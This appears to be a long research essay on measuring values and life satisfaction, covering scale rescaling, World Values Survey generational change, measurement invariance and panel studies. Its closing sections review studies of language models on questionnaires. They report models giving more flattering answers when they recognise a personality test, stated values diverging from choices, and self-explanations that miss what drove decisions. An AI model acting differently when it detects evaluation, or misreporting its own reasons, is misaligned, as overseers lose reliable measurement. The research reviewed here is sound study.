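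People may also have become more resilient, since savings, counselling or less stigma could soften the loss of a job. Harrison finds this less plausible than rescaling, and resilience to misfortune would not explain why a happy event like moving in together lost some of its effect. But rescaling has a difficulty too. In one of the checks, allowing the effects to vary with income did not remove the decline. If people had become stricter in their ratings because they were richer, it should have removed at least some of it. People may still have rescaled for another reason, but rising material expectations, the usual explanation, do not seem to be responsible.

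The method also cannot detect a shift of the whole scale, because a shift leaves the differences between scores unchanged. If the bottom of the scale had moved down by about 4 points while the scale stretched, Germans would be no more satisfied than in the 1990s. Harrison therefore treats the 54% correction as a plausible upper bound on the bias from stretching.

### Ratings and drastic decisions

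A third test uses satisfaction ratings to predict what people do. In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, Kaiser and Oswald (2022) analysed data on about 700,000 people in Germany, Australia and Britain. They found that people who gave low ratings were more likely to leave their job, partner or neighbourhood soon afterwards, and that the relationship was close to a straight line. Someone who rated their job 2 out of 7, for example, had a 25% chance of quitting in the next quarter, according to Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships*.

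If the meaning of a satisfaction score has changed, its link with decisions such as leaving a job or ending a relationship should change too. Harrison tested this informally before writing the life-events paper, looking at those two decisions and at hospital admissions between 1990 and 2022. Harrison expected rescaling to weaken the link, but low satisfaction predicted these events at least as strongly as before, and perhaps slightly more so. This looked like evidence against rescaling, but Harrison later withdrew the analysis after readers found problems with the method.

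The main problem is that a stretched scale need not weaken the link between reported satisfaction and quitting. Suppose the chance of quitting falls by 4 percentage points for each point of real satisfaction. If the scale stretches by a factor of 1.54, each reported point covers 1.54 of the old ones, so the chance of quitting falls by about 6 percentage points per reported point. With a straight-line relationship like the one Kaiser and Oswald found, stretching should therefore make the link stronger, and a shift without stretching should leave the slope unchanged. The link would weaken only if the relationship were curved, with unhappiness mattering most among the very unhappy. A slightly stronger link is compatible with a little stretching but hard to reconcile with a factor of 1.54.

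Decisions to leave a marriage or a job also depend on the alternatives. Divorce has become more acceptable and changing jobs more normal, so people may now leave at a level of dissatisfaction they would once have put up with. If better alternatives also make people rate their present lives more strictly, ratings and decisions will shift together, and the link between them can stay the same while the scale changes. A stable link is therefore weak evidence that people still use the scale in the same way.

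### How people choose a number

Each of these methods assumes that people use the scale in an orderly way. In an experiment that Prati and Senik describe, Bernard van Praag and colleagues asked people to match ages to five labels from "young" to "old". Participants divided the maximum life expectancy of the time into five equal steps of 15 years, so "old" started at 60. If they had expected to live to 90 and divided it the same way, "old" would have started at 72, and a 65-year-old would no longer have been labelled "old". Rescaling of life satisfaction would work in the same way, except that the top of the scale would be the best life people can imagine instead of the longest.

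Kaiser and Lepinteur's *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2026) also finds that people space the numbers nearly evenly. This does not show that the numbers mean the same thing over time, however. When Prati and Senik asked Americans directly, most said that what they meant by 0 and 10 had changed to some extent.

*Evidence Against the Simple Validity of Life Satisfaction Scales* (Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues, 2024) used long interviews to examine the standard assumptions of statistical work on satisfaction, including that the points on the scale are evenly spaced and that different people's ratings are comparable. It concluded that the ratings cannot simply be taken at face value. To give a rating, people have to decide which parts of their lives count and which other lives to compare them with. Someone who practises gratitude by thinking of people who are ill may give a higher number without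 any change in their circumstances. By contrast, *The comparability of subjective scales*, from the Happier Lives Institute, tentatively argues that a point on the scale means much the same across people and years. Differences in how individuals use the scale distort a national trend only if the average person's standard changes over time.

### What a value question would need

To apply Prati and Senik's method to a value, researchers would have to ask people in every survey round how strongly they hold it now and how strongly they held it five years ago. They would also need a separate estimate of the memory bias for that value over the full five years. This bias might run in the opposite direction from the one for life satisfaction, because people whose opinions have changed may believe, or claim, that they always thought as they do now.

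Suppose a man rated his support for same-sex marriage at 3 out of 10 in 1996 and 8 in 2022, using the scale the same way both times. If in 2022 he remembers his earlier position as a 6, the method will treat the 3-point difference as a downward shift in the scale and correct his 2022 answer from 8 to 5. A real change of 5 points would shrink to 2. Asking people directly how much they have changed would not avoid the problem, although *Why you should measure subjective changes* (Kaiser and Prati, 2025) finds that this works better than comparing separate ratings for life satisfaction.

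The life-events method would need something that affects a value equally in every decade, and it is hard to think of an example. Interviewers might instead describe the same fictional official in every survey, one who lets a racist give a speech but not teach in a school, and ask people to rate how tolerant the official is. If the average rating fell from 7 to 5, people's standard for tolerance would have risen, and researchers could adjust people's ratings of their own tolerance to match. Studies that have used such descriptions for life satisfaction usually find modest rescaling, according to Harrison, but few long-running surveys include them. The descriptions also work only if people in different decades picture the same official, and someone who has come to see racist speech as dangerous may picture a different one.

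## Generational change in the World Values Survey and in repeated interviews

The World Values Survey, which began in 1981, has covered about 100 countries with around 90% of the world's population. Its best-known result is that people who grow up in richer and safer societies give more tolerant answers than their parents. From the 1970s on, the political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that the generations really do hold different values, and that a country's values therefore change mainly as younger generations replace older ones.

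Inglehart (2007) bases his account of generational change on two hypotheses. The scarcity hypothesis is that people want most what they lack, so prosperity turns their attention from income and physical safety towards goals such as self-expression. The socialisation hypothesis is that people form their basic values while growing up and mostly keep them. Together they predict a long delay between economic growth and its effect on a society's values. If a country became rich in 1960, its young adults should have had different values by 1980, but most of its population would have had them only decades later.

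Inglehart's collaborator Christian Welzel developed the theory further, and measures what he calls emancipative values, people's desire to run their own lives and to let others do the same. Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, lists the twelve questions in Welzel's index, which fall into four groups:

| Component | Answers that raise the score |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Naming independence and imagination, but not obedience, as qualities children should learn |
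| Choice | Finding divorce, abortion and homosexuality acceptable |
| Equality | Disagreeing that education matters more for boys, that men should come first when jobs are scarce, and that men make better political leaders |
| Voice | Giving priority to free speech, to people's say in government and to their say at work and in the community |

### How much of the change is generational

Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on Hard-to-Discuss Topics Change More via Cohort Replacement*, examined 56 of the survey's questions in eight countries between 1981 and 2020. They fitted two statistical models to each question. One predicts a person's answer only from when the person was born, as if nobody changed after their youth. The other also lets each generation's average rise or fall over the years. They then divided the share of variation that the first model explains by the share that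 the second explains:

τ = R² (birth year only) / R² (birth year and change over time)

If τ is near 1, allowing generations to change adds almost nothing.

Acceptance of homosexuality changed more consistently across the eight countries than anything else. In the United States, τ for this question was about 0.67. τ compares how well the models explain differences between respondents, not how much the national average moved, so this figure does not mean that generational replacement caused two-thirds of the change. In one of Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey's invented examples, τ is 0.72 even though people in every generation change their minds considerably. The American figure is therefore compatible with many adults having changed their answers, as they must have on same-sex marriage.

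Other researchers think Inglehart underestimated how much adults' values change. Tormos (2020), in *The Rhythm of Modernization*, finds that values in developed countries have changed much faster than generational replacement can explain, and that many baby boomers who were churchgoing and morally conservative when young later stopped being either. *Postmaterialist Values and Adult Political Learning* also reports significant changes within each generation in Western Europe.

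In his later work *Cultural Evolution*, Inglehart describes attitudes to gay people and gender equality as changing in two stages. Tolerance first grew slowly as generations replaced one another. Eventually the new norms seemed dominant in rich countries, and people there came under pressure to conform. Such pressure could change what people say without changing what they think, so even on Inglehart's theory the second, faster stage may be partly a change in expression.

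Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey asked 802 people in the eight countries how hard most of their compatriots would find it to discuss each question. Abortion, euthanasia and suicide were among the hardest topics in most countries. Answers on harder topics did not clearly change more, but generational differences accounted for more of the variation in them. An increase of one standard deviation in difficulty went with a rise of about 0.15 in τ. This is some evidence against changed expression, because if a new norm about what people may say had caused most of the change, all generations should have shifted together on the most sensitive topics. The evidence is not strong, since people who learned in their youth not to say something may keep quiet about it all their lives.

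### Testing whether a question works the same way everywhere

Comparing scores on the index requires measurement invariance. *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* explains the usual test, which treats each answer as the sum of an intercept and a weighted attitude, plus random error:

answer = intercept + weight × attitude

Suppose the attitude is a general acceptance of personal choice and the question is how acceptable divorce is, from 1 to 10. In one country the intercept is 1 and the weight is 1, so someone with an attitude of 4 answers 5. A second country can differ in three ways:

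- **Different items.** Acceptance of divorce may have nothing to do with acceptance of abortion or homosexuality there. The weight is then zero, and the question does not belong in the scale.
- **Different weights.** If the weight is 0.5, people whose attitudes differ by 2 points give answers that differ by only 1. Researchers need equal weights to compare how strongly the attitude goes with, say, education.
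- **Different intercepts.** If the translation makes divorce sound milder, the intercept might be 3. Someone with an attitude of 4 then answers 7 instead of 5, and the country looks more tolerant than it is. To compare averages, researchers need equal intercepts as well.

Researchers fit the model with these quantities free to differ between countries, then force them to be equal and check how much worse the model fits.

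Alemán and Woods ran such tests in 2016 on World Values Survey data from 1981 to 2014. As Sokolov reports, they concluded that the survey's value scales were mostly not comparable "except among a small number of Western post-industrial societies." For emancipative values, however, they used only eleven of the twelve questions and covered only four of Welzel's ten cultural zones. Three of those four zones were represented by one country each.

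Sokolov tested the index in all ten zones, and it failed even the weakest requirement, that the same items belong to the scale everywhere. Every zone had at least one item whose weight was very low, negative or indistinguishable from zero. Even the three most developed Western zones differed from one another. Only the three questions about choice passed a looser test that allows small differences in weights and intercepts.

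### Judging an index by what it predicts

Welzel and Inglehart accept that the items correlate weakly within many countries, but deny that this matters. In *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016), they propose judging an index by how it relates to other variables. They treat emancipative values as a *formative* index, a total that researchers define, much as a price index adds up the prices of bread and petrol even if the two don't move together. In a *reflective* index, one underlying attitude causes all the answers, so the answers should correlate. They report that their value measures account for 60% to 80% of the differences between about 100 countries in development, cultural legacy and the performance of institutions.

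Welzel adds in *Measurement Equivalence?* that the tests penalise countries with extreme averages. If 97% of a population rejects both abortion and homosexuality, the correlation between the two answers depends on the remaining 3%, and the questions may look unrelated when they are not.

Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that Welzel and colleagues do not adequately justify treating values as formative. They also point out that statistical methods for ordered answer categories can handle extreme averages. Sokolov had used one of these methods, and the index still failed. Their most important objection is that comparing how the index relates to other variables across countries already assumes that its scores are comparable, which is the point in dispute.

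Good predictions can also come from shared errors. Individuals' random mistakes cancel out in a national average, but a national habit of choosing extreme answers does not, and it can push several averages in the same direction. In a simulation, Sokolov found that such errors could easily double a correlation. The one correction possible with real data had a smaller effect, weakening the correlation between a country's acceptance of choice and its people's willingness to fight for their country from −0.50 to −0.44.

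Even if the index genuinely predicts democracy, only some of its components may be responsible. Across about 60 countries, a measure of effective democracy correlated at 0.83 with the whole index and, among its components, at 0.81 with choice, 0.73 with equality, 0.58 with voice and 0.57 with autonomy. Choice and equality together explained 66% of the variation in democracy, compared with 69% for the full index. Rudnev objects in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?* that a middling score could mean tolerance of homosexuality, a belief in children's independence or a moderate amount of both.

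Zhirkov and Welzel (2024) continue the dispute in *Rethinking Measurement Equivalence in Comparative Political Research*, questioning whether a failed test shows that people in different countries understand the questions differently. Some indices may be better treated as formative, meaning that their items together define the concept and need not share a common cause. *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* makes that case for a measure of misunderstandings of democracy, such as the belief that military rule is an essential part of it. The argument is less convincing for emancipative values, because Welzel originally supported the index with factor analysis, a method for detecting a common cause behind the answers.

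### Comparing years instead of countries

Most of these objections concern comparisons between countries. A Swedish translation that makes divorce sound milder raises the Swedish average equally in 1981 and 2020, so it does not affect the Swedish trend. Neither does a constant sensitivity bias, or a national habit of giving extreme answers if that habit lasts. Alemán and Woods compared zones and countries, as did Sokolov, so their results do not show whether the questions kept their meaning over time.

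However, trends in a combined score are ambiguous too. If the choice component rises by 0.4 and the other three stay level, the index rises by 0.1, which a reader could mistake for a small general increase in the desire for freedom. Comparing generations also requires that people born in 1930 and people born in 1990 understand obedience or imagination in a child in the same way.

Even a successful test across years would not show that people had stayed equally candid. Suppose a new norm leads everyone to rate divorce, abortion and homosexuality one point more acceptable than they privately find them. If the three questions have equal weights, their scores will rise together and remain correlated as before, and the whole rise will appear in the model as a change in attitude. The test could detect the norm only if the norm affected some questions more than others.

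### Lasting change or a return to a baseline

The World Values Survey questions different people each time, so it cannot show whether any individual has changed. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) uses repeated interviews to compare two accounts of how people answer. In both accounts, *yₜ* is a person's answer at interview *t*, and *νₜ* is any new influence on that answer.

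Active updating: yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + νₜ

Settled dispositions: yₜ = U + νₜ

Under active updating, a new influence changes the starting point for a person's next answer, whereas under settled dispositions the influence wears off and the person returns to a fixed baseline, *U*. For example, a man who thinks working mothers neglect their children might get to know one and then tell an interviewer the opposite. Under active updating, he will still give the new answer two years later. Under settled dispositions, he will probably have gone back to his old one.

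Two interviews cannot distinguish the accounts, because the man has changed his answer in both. With three, Kiley and Vaisey could predict the last answer from the first two:

expected y₃ = α + φβy₂ + (1 − φ)βy₁

If people have settled baselines, their first and second answers predict the third equally well, and φ is 0.5. If changes last, the second answer predicts the third better, and φ moves towards 1. For someone who answered 2 and then 4, with α at 0 and β at 1, the predicted third answer is 3 when φ is 0.5 and 4 when φ is 1. The quantity β measures consistency and is 0 when people answer at random.

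The data came from the General Social Survey, which interviewed three groups of Americans three times each, at two-year intervals, between 2006 and 2014. Of 183 questions and scales, 75 showed no sign of updating, and most values of φ lay between 0.5 and 0.6. Between the first two interviews, for example, 257 of 2,259 people changed their answer on whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. If all of them had been wavering around a baseline, about 129 would have kept the new answer at the third interview, but 147 did.

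Kiley and Vaisey conclude that about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, showed lasting change, which looks too low. If 37 of the 257 had really changed and kept their new answer, and half of the other 220 had kept theirs by chance, the total would also be 147. Those 37 people would be 1.6% of the sample. Kiley and Vaisey put lasting change below 1% for most questions and below 5% for all of them, but these limits should probably be about twice as high.

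Such small rates of change can still produce a large trend if nearly everyone who changes moves in the same direction. Support for same-sex marriage rose by about 3.4 percentage points every two years, so lasting change in 4% or 5% of people between interviews could account for the whole rise.

### The exceptions

The question about confidence in the executive branch of the federal government showed the most lasting change. Its φ was 0.95 in the group whose first two interviews fell on either side of Barack Obama's first inauguration, and 0.57 in the group interviewed entirely under Obama. After the inauguration the question referred to a different administration, so people may have changed their answers without changing what they wanted from a government. Changes also tended to last when they involved habits or possessions, such as going to church, going to bars or owning a gun.

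Age made a consistent difference on only 22 questions, and on 14 of these, younger people updated more. For instance, people showed no lasting change after age 30 in whether they called themselves liberal or conservative.

Answers to all six questions about gay rights showed lasting change. Kiley and Vaisey had expected this because Obama and other leading politicians came out in favour of same-sex marriage in those years. Emerson and Essenburg, by contrast, found little change among the Americans they followed from 2006 to 2012. Kiley and Vaisey's results may even understate the change, because a shift that moves everyone's answers equally changes α but not φ. Support for legal marijuana also grew, but with only weak signs of updating, which suggests that most of that growth came from generational replacement.

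*A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021), by the same researchers, re-examines these questions with a different statistical method, which uses the full pattern of all three answers. Analysing the three groups separately gave 536 sets of data. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of these and active updating in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. Sixty-nine questions favoured settled dispositions in all three groups. Only three favoured updating in all three groups: those about reading a newspaper, having a gun at home and going to a bar.

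None of those three questions is about gay rights, so the evidence that individuals lastingly changed their views on gay rights is weaker than the first study suggested. However, splitting the sample in three makes a rare change harder to detect.

The count of settled questions also provides little evidence about periods of fast change, because most questions showed hardly any trend. A model in which neither individuals' baselines nor the average answer changed fit about 83% of the data sets acceptably.

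### Longer panels and answers made up on the spot

Four years may be too short to detect rare but lasting changes in people. If 1% of people change lastingly every two years, only 2% will have changed after four years, but about 10% after twenty. Philipp Lersch (2023) used longer panels and found that people do change in adulthood, though Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey note that these changes are small compared with the lasting differences between people.

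People may not have opinions to change. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse argued that many people have no consistent beliefs about political issues, and that much of the variation in their answers is random. Zaller and Feldman's theory that people answer from whatever is most on their minds raises a similar doubt. A φ of 0.5 cannot refute either view, because it would result both from firm opinions that people report carelessly and from a slight leaning that they mostly ignore.

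The consistency measure, β, is more informative. People answered fairly consistently on abortion, same-sex marriage and party loyalty, which suggests that they held real opinions, but much less consistently on government spending. Their ratings of racial stereotypes were so inconsistent that Kiley and Vaisey see little point in asking for them repeatedly. White respondents' low ratings of Black people's intelligence and work habits may therefore describe white Americans as a group better than they describe the individuals who gave them.

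*Three Papers on Culture, Time, and Attitudes* (Kiley 2021) extended the analysis to 544 questions from ten panels. People's answers were stable on average over the long term but often very unstable in the short term. Converse's doubt thus seems to apply to many people on many questions, though on every question some people held a steady opinion.

Even the lasting change on gay rights fits Zaller and Feldman's theory, because leading politicians permanently changed their positions and people kept hearing the new message.

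### Why lasting answers need not be private ones

A change in someone's answers that lasts for years is unlikely to come from carelessness or a passing mood. But someone who privately supported same-sex marriage in 2006, first said so in 2008 and repeated it in 2010 would give the same answers as an opponent who had changed their mind. Public commitments may even last longer than private conclusions. Kiley and Vaisey found more lasting change in party membership than in political ideology, and suggest that other people help hold a person to a public change. Someone who has told friends and family that they support same-sex marriage may find it awkward to take it back, even if they later change their mind.

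Differences between generations may also reflect either changed values or changed expression. People who grow up after a norm has changed learn what is acceptable to say while they are forming their values, and they may keep both for life. If they also come to believe what their parents only professed, as Kuran argues can happen, the generations' values really do differ, even though the change began as pretence. These surveys interview people from about age 18, which is too late to observe how they learned their values or what was acceptable to say.

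Adding a list experiment to a panel's first interview would help distinguish changed values from changed expression. Researchers could later take the people who switched from opposing same-sex marriage to supporting it and calculate that group's list estimate from the first interview. If most were already supporters by that measure, they had been hiding their view, and if almost none were, they probably changed their minds. The estimate would again be noisy. In a panel of 2,000 in which 4% switched, the group would contain 80 people, and with the typical values from Blair and colleagues the standard error would be about 20 points. That is precise enough to tell a group made up almost entirely of hidden supporters from one with almost none, but a mixture would be hard to measure.

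## Language models answering questionnaires about values

Kiley and Vaisey had only three interviews with each person in their panels. A language model can answer the same questionnaire thousands of times, with no memory of earlier attempts. A language model is a program that developers train on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to answer questions helpfully and avoid giving offence, a stage called post-training. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and researchers have given these models many of the surveys that psychologists use to measure personality and values.

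*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) includes typical instructions. The model reads a short description of a person and the question "How much like you is this person?" It must reply with one of six phrases, from "Very much like me" to "Not like me at all", and any other reply counts as invalid.

### Answers that change when the test is recognisable

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave models a 100-item personality test, varying the number of questions in each prompt and starting a new conversation for every prompt. When GPT-4 received 20 questions at a time instead of one, its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02 on a five-point scale. Its scores for the four traits that people generally admire, such as agreeableness and conscientiousness, rose by 0.73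 to 0.96 points. The average change was 1.20 times the standard deviation among people, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to above 88% of it.

Models recognised the test more easily when they saw more questions. Given five questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify a personality survey with over 90% accuracy, compared with 45% for GPT-3.5. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking such a survey had about the same effect on its answers as showing it five questions at once. Newer models' answers also shifted more. When the number of questions rose from one to ten, Llama 3's answers moved by 0.98 standard deviations and Llama 2's by 0.18.

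A growing tendency to agree with everything could explain some of this shift. Salecha and colleagues tested this with two reworded versions of the test, one in which agreeing always raised a trait score and one in which it always lowered it. GPT-4's answers shifted in the desirable direction on both, by 1.15 and 0.54 standard deviations respectively. Their average, about 0.85, is a rough estimate of the shift without any tendency to agree.

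Later models show similar shifts, with exceptions. O'Malley (2026), in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, had four models from 2024 answer health questionnaires as "a random member of the public". In 14 of 16 comparisons, the models gave healthier answers when they received all the questions together. GPT-4o's anxiety score, for instance, fell from 13.0 to 7.6, but GPT-4o mini reported more drinking.

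GPT-4o gave more realistic answers about anxiety, depression and lifestyle to the full questionnaire than to isolated questions. The average anxiety score in the general population is about 3, so the isolated answers described an unusually anxious member of the public. O'Malley also points out that a longer prompt may set a more clinical tone, or pull answers towards the middle of the scale, without the model treating the questions as a test of itself.

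Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tested nine newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, by having each play 50 invented characters. When told to make a good impression instead of answering honestly, all nine models gave more desirable ratings on all five traits. The effect mostly disappeared when the models had to choose between pairs of equally flattering statements: only 4 of 45 comparisons still showed a significant shift. The experiment shows that instructions can easily change ratings, but it doesn't measure how far these models shift without being told to.

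Without such instructions, GPT-5 still describes itself in flattering terms. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, the model scored 4.69 out of 5 for conscientiousness and 2.11 for neuroticism, compared with human averages of 3.55 and 3.04. Researchers can't check these scores against an outside record, as they can check survey reports of voting against official turnout figures, so they have begun comparing models' answers with their choices.

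### Stated values and choices

Economists distinguish *stated preferences*, which people report when asked, from *revealed preferences*, which researchers infer from their choices. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in ten models and 47 Americans. Each completed a standard questionnaire on ten basic values, such as security, achievement and benevolence, then chose what to do in everyday dilemmas taken from Reddit, where each of four options reflected a different value. The correlation between how highly they rated the values and how often they chose the options reflecting them was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the humans.

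The difference between models and people is too small to mean much, because a correlation of 0.32 across only ten values has a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 0.8. The ten models are also not ten independent tests, since their choices were almost identical.

The models' choices also correlated with the human average at 0.99, and their questionnaire answers did so at 0.91. If models and people agree this closely, and the choices of both differ from their questionnaire answers, the two instruments probably measure different things. In one dilemma, a separated parent learns that the other parent plans to take their three-year-old to a new partner's house. One option is to propose a meeting to clarify what they had agreed about new partners. Someone could choose that option because it is sensible advice, whatever they value most.

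Broad values and traits predict specific behaviour poorly. Even in people, correlations between broad personality traits and specific behaviour rarely exceed about 0.20. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*) asked 11 models about narrower intentions, such as whether they would turn over cards carefully in a gambling game, and then had them do the task. Within one conversation, intentions and related attitudes correlated with behaviour at 0.40 across three tasks, much as they do in people, but broad traits did not predict behaviour.

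Most of that link disappeared when the questions and the task were in separate conversations, most completely for sycophancy, the tendency to go along with other people's opinions. Part of the apparent consistency therefore came from the model's earlier answers still being in the text it was continuing.

### When a model may answer "it depends"

The rules for answering can matter more than the choice of model. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) took 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, and asked 24 models which value in each possible pair should take priority. They also gave the models 3,000 dilemmas and counted each choice as a win for the values behind the chosen action. This gave each model a stated and a revealed ranking of the values, which they compared using a rank correlation.

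When the models had to pick a side every time, the correlation varied widely and was about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B. When they could also answer "equal" or "it depends" to the abstract questions, the correlation rose for most models, reaching about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. When they could give those answers in the dilemmas too, it fell to around zero or below for many models.

Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings, which explains both changes. A model with no general priority between privacy and creativity must still name one when neutral answers aren't allowed, and its arbitrary answer affects the stated ranking. Allowing neutral answers removes these weak comparisons. In the dilemmas, however, some models gave neutral answers so often that few decisions remained. If a model avoided choosing in 90% of the dilemmas, for example, only 300 decisions would be left to rank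 16 values.

None of the three correlations measures the true size of the gap, because the first counts arbitrary answers as preferences and the last excludes most of some models' answers. "It depends" may also be the most accurate answer to whether truthfulness matters more than privacy. Zaller and Feldman's work suggests that many people would say the same about political questions if surveys allowed it.

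Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated value ranking into its instructions and told it to follow that ranking in the dilemmas. This often made the model's choices match the ranking less closely, including for every Claude model they tested. If the models had only needed a reminder of their stated values, the instruction should have improved the match.

### Reasoning before giving advice

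*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) tested whether models follow their stated values more closely when they reason first. It used 4,941 situations in which someone asks for advice. For each situation, a model stated whether good advice would encourage, discourage or be neutral towards each of ten values. It then gave its advice twice, once straight away and once after four steps of written reasoning. Another model judged which values the advice encouraged or discouraged.

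The table shows how well the advice matched the stated values in a sample of 500 situations. A perfect match would score 1.

| Model | Advice straight away | Advice after reasoning | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.303 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.302 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.307 |

Reasoning made the match slightly worse in three models and slightly better in Gemini 3 Flash. All four differences are larger than chance would easily produce, but they are small compared with the distance from a perfect match.

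Some of that distance comes from the scoring, which counts advice as neutral towards any value it does not mention. If a model says that seven values deserve encouragement but its reply mentions only three, the other four count as mismatches, although a helpful reply could hardly cover all seven. The judging model also agreed only moderately well with human judges.

Values such as power and achievement often appeared in GPT-4o's reasoning but not in its advice. Rakshit and colleagues suggest that post-training favours socially acceptable replies. Good deliberation could also produce this pattern, since it involves considering motives and deciding against some of them. The scores do not distinguish between these explanations.

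### The reasons models give

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, compared what models say influenced a decision with what seems to have influenced it. The models chose between two options, such as two drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and named the attribute that mattered most. From 400 such problems in each subject area, Freedman and Toni estimated how much weight a model gave each attribute:

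log odds of choosing A = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄

Each *d* is the number of levels by which A beats B on an attribute, and each β is the weight of that attribute. As an invented example, suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.5, safety has a weight of 1, and β₀ is zero. If A is one level better on efficacy, B is two levels better on safety, and they are otherwise equal, the sum is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. The formula therefore predicts that the model will choose B, mainly because of safety.

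On new problems, the formula predicted 80.4% of the models' choices, but the attribute a model named matched the formula's top attribute only 61.0% of the time. Many of the mismatches occurred when the top two attributes were nearly equal in importance. The model and the formula disagreed 42% of the time in the quarter of cases where those attributes were closest, compared with 11% in the quarter where they were furthest apart.

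To compare the formula with the models' explanations, Freedman and Toni took 314 cases where the two disagreed and removed the information about one attribute at a time. The model's choice changed in 59% of cases when they removed the attribute picked out by the formula, and in 36% when they removed the one the model had named. The models' explanations were thus informative but less accurate than a simple formula fitted to their behaviour.

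Reasoning helped more here than in the advice study. For GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3 14B, the named attribute matched the formula more often with reasoning switched on, in all three subject areas. For Ministral 3 14B it matched less often, though that comparison used two differently trained versions of the model.

### An apparent move to the right

In 2025, researchers reported that successive versions of ChatGPT had moved to the right on a political test. Each version is a separate model, so comparing them is more like comparing generations than interviewing one person repeatedly. The newer versions may lean further right in everything they write, but other changes between versions could have produced the same test result.

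One possibility is that the newer versions refuse more questions. Suppose an old version averages −6 on a scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right). If a new version would give the same answers but refuses a representative third of the questions, and researchers score refusals as zero, its average is −4. If researchers leave refusals out instead, the average still moves right when the new version mainly refuses the questions on which the old one was furthest left.

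This kind of error is likely to shift measured values to the right. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models tended to be politically neutral before post-training and left-leaning after it. If a model starts on the left, anything that moves its answers towards the middle will look like a move to the right. Forcing the model to choose an answer can also do this, because a model that would otherwise say "it depends" may pick sides almost at random.

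A change in the tendency to agree could also shift the score. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a personality test with roughly equal numbers of statements describing traits and their opposites. People who agree with "I worry about things" tend to disagree with "I keep my cool", but models that agreed more with one kind of statement tended to agree more with the other too. This tendency to favour one end of the scale accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9% to 16% of that between people. It was weaker in the most capable models, so it may matter less for ChatGPT.

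Its effect on a political score depends on how the test is balanced. Let θ be a model's political position on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right), *b* the amount it adds to every answer regardless of content, and *r* the share of statements where agreeing counts as left-wing. Following the formula that Meyer and colleagues use for personality, the score is

score = θ + (1 − 2r)b

If half the statements are left-wing and half are right-wing, the habit's effect on the score cancels out. If only a quarter are left-wing and the rest are right-wing, a rise in *b* from 0 to 0.6 between versions moves the score 0.3 points to the right, even though θ has not changed.

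The wording of the researchers' instructions also affects the results. When Huang and colleagues reworded their instructions in five ways, questionnaire scores varied by about 9% of their average, compared with 2.5% for choices in scenarios. Results from different versions of a model are therefore comparable only if the wording and the number of questions per prompt stay the same.

Finally, companies change their models' default style. A version that has learned to be cautious about controversial subjects may answer "agree" where an earlier one answered "strongly agree". If it is equally cautious when people ask it for political advice, its behaviour has changed too, but it has become more cautious, not more conservative.

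Repeating the test thousands of times would rule out chance but none of these explanations. The shift would be more convincing if it also appeared on a balanced test with a neutral option, and in ordinary tasks such as summarising a political debate. Researchers can still put new questions to an old version of a model if the company has kept it available, which they cannot do with the Americans of 1996. Until the shift passes such checks, a change in the test score is weak evidence that ChatGPT's political leanings changed.

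### How far the human vocabulary applies

Terms that describe only patterns in answers apply to models without much trouble. A model can have a tendency to agree, and a question can fail measurement invariance between two versions of ChatGPT just as it can between two countries.

*Social desirability bias* describes what Salecha and colleagues found, but the cause may differ from the cause in people. Post-training can make socially desirable answers more likely in every setting, even with no interviewer or other audience to impress. Methods that reduce the bias in people may therefore fail with models. Weeber and colleagues had people and models rate fictional individuals whose religion or nationality was one detail among several, which makes it less obvious to people that the study is about prejudice. German respondents still rated people from mainly Muslim countries less favourably, but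 some models rated Syrians above Poles. Post-trained models tended to favour marginalised groups in this study but showed bias against them in less explicit tests.

*Sensitivity bias* is harder to apply to language models because there may be no true answer to measure it against. It is unclear, for instance, what would make "I worry about things" true of GPT-5. Researchers could use the model's typical behaviour as the standard, but they would first have to decide which situations to include.

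*Preference falsification* is harder still to establish. Even in people, a gap between saying and doing does not prove it. A man who says he values his health but never exercises may be lazy or care more about other things, without misleading anyone. Gaps between what models say and do may also arise without any hidden preference, through mismatched instruments, arbitrary forced choices or the models' poor insight into their own decisions.

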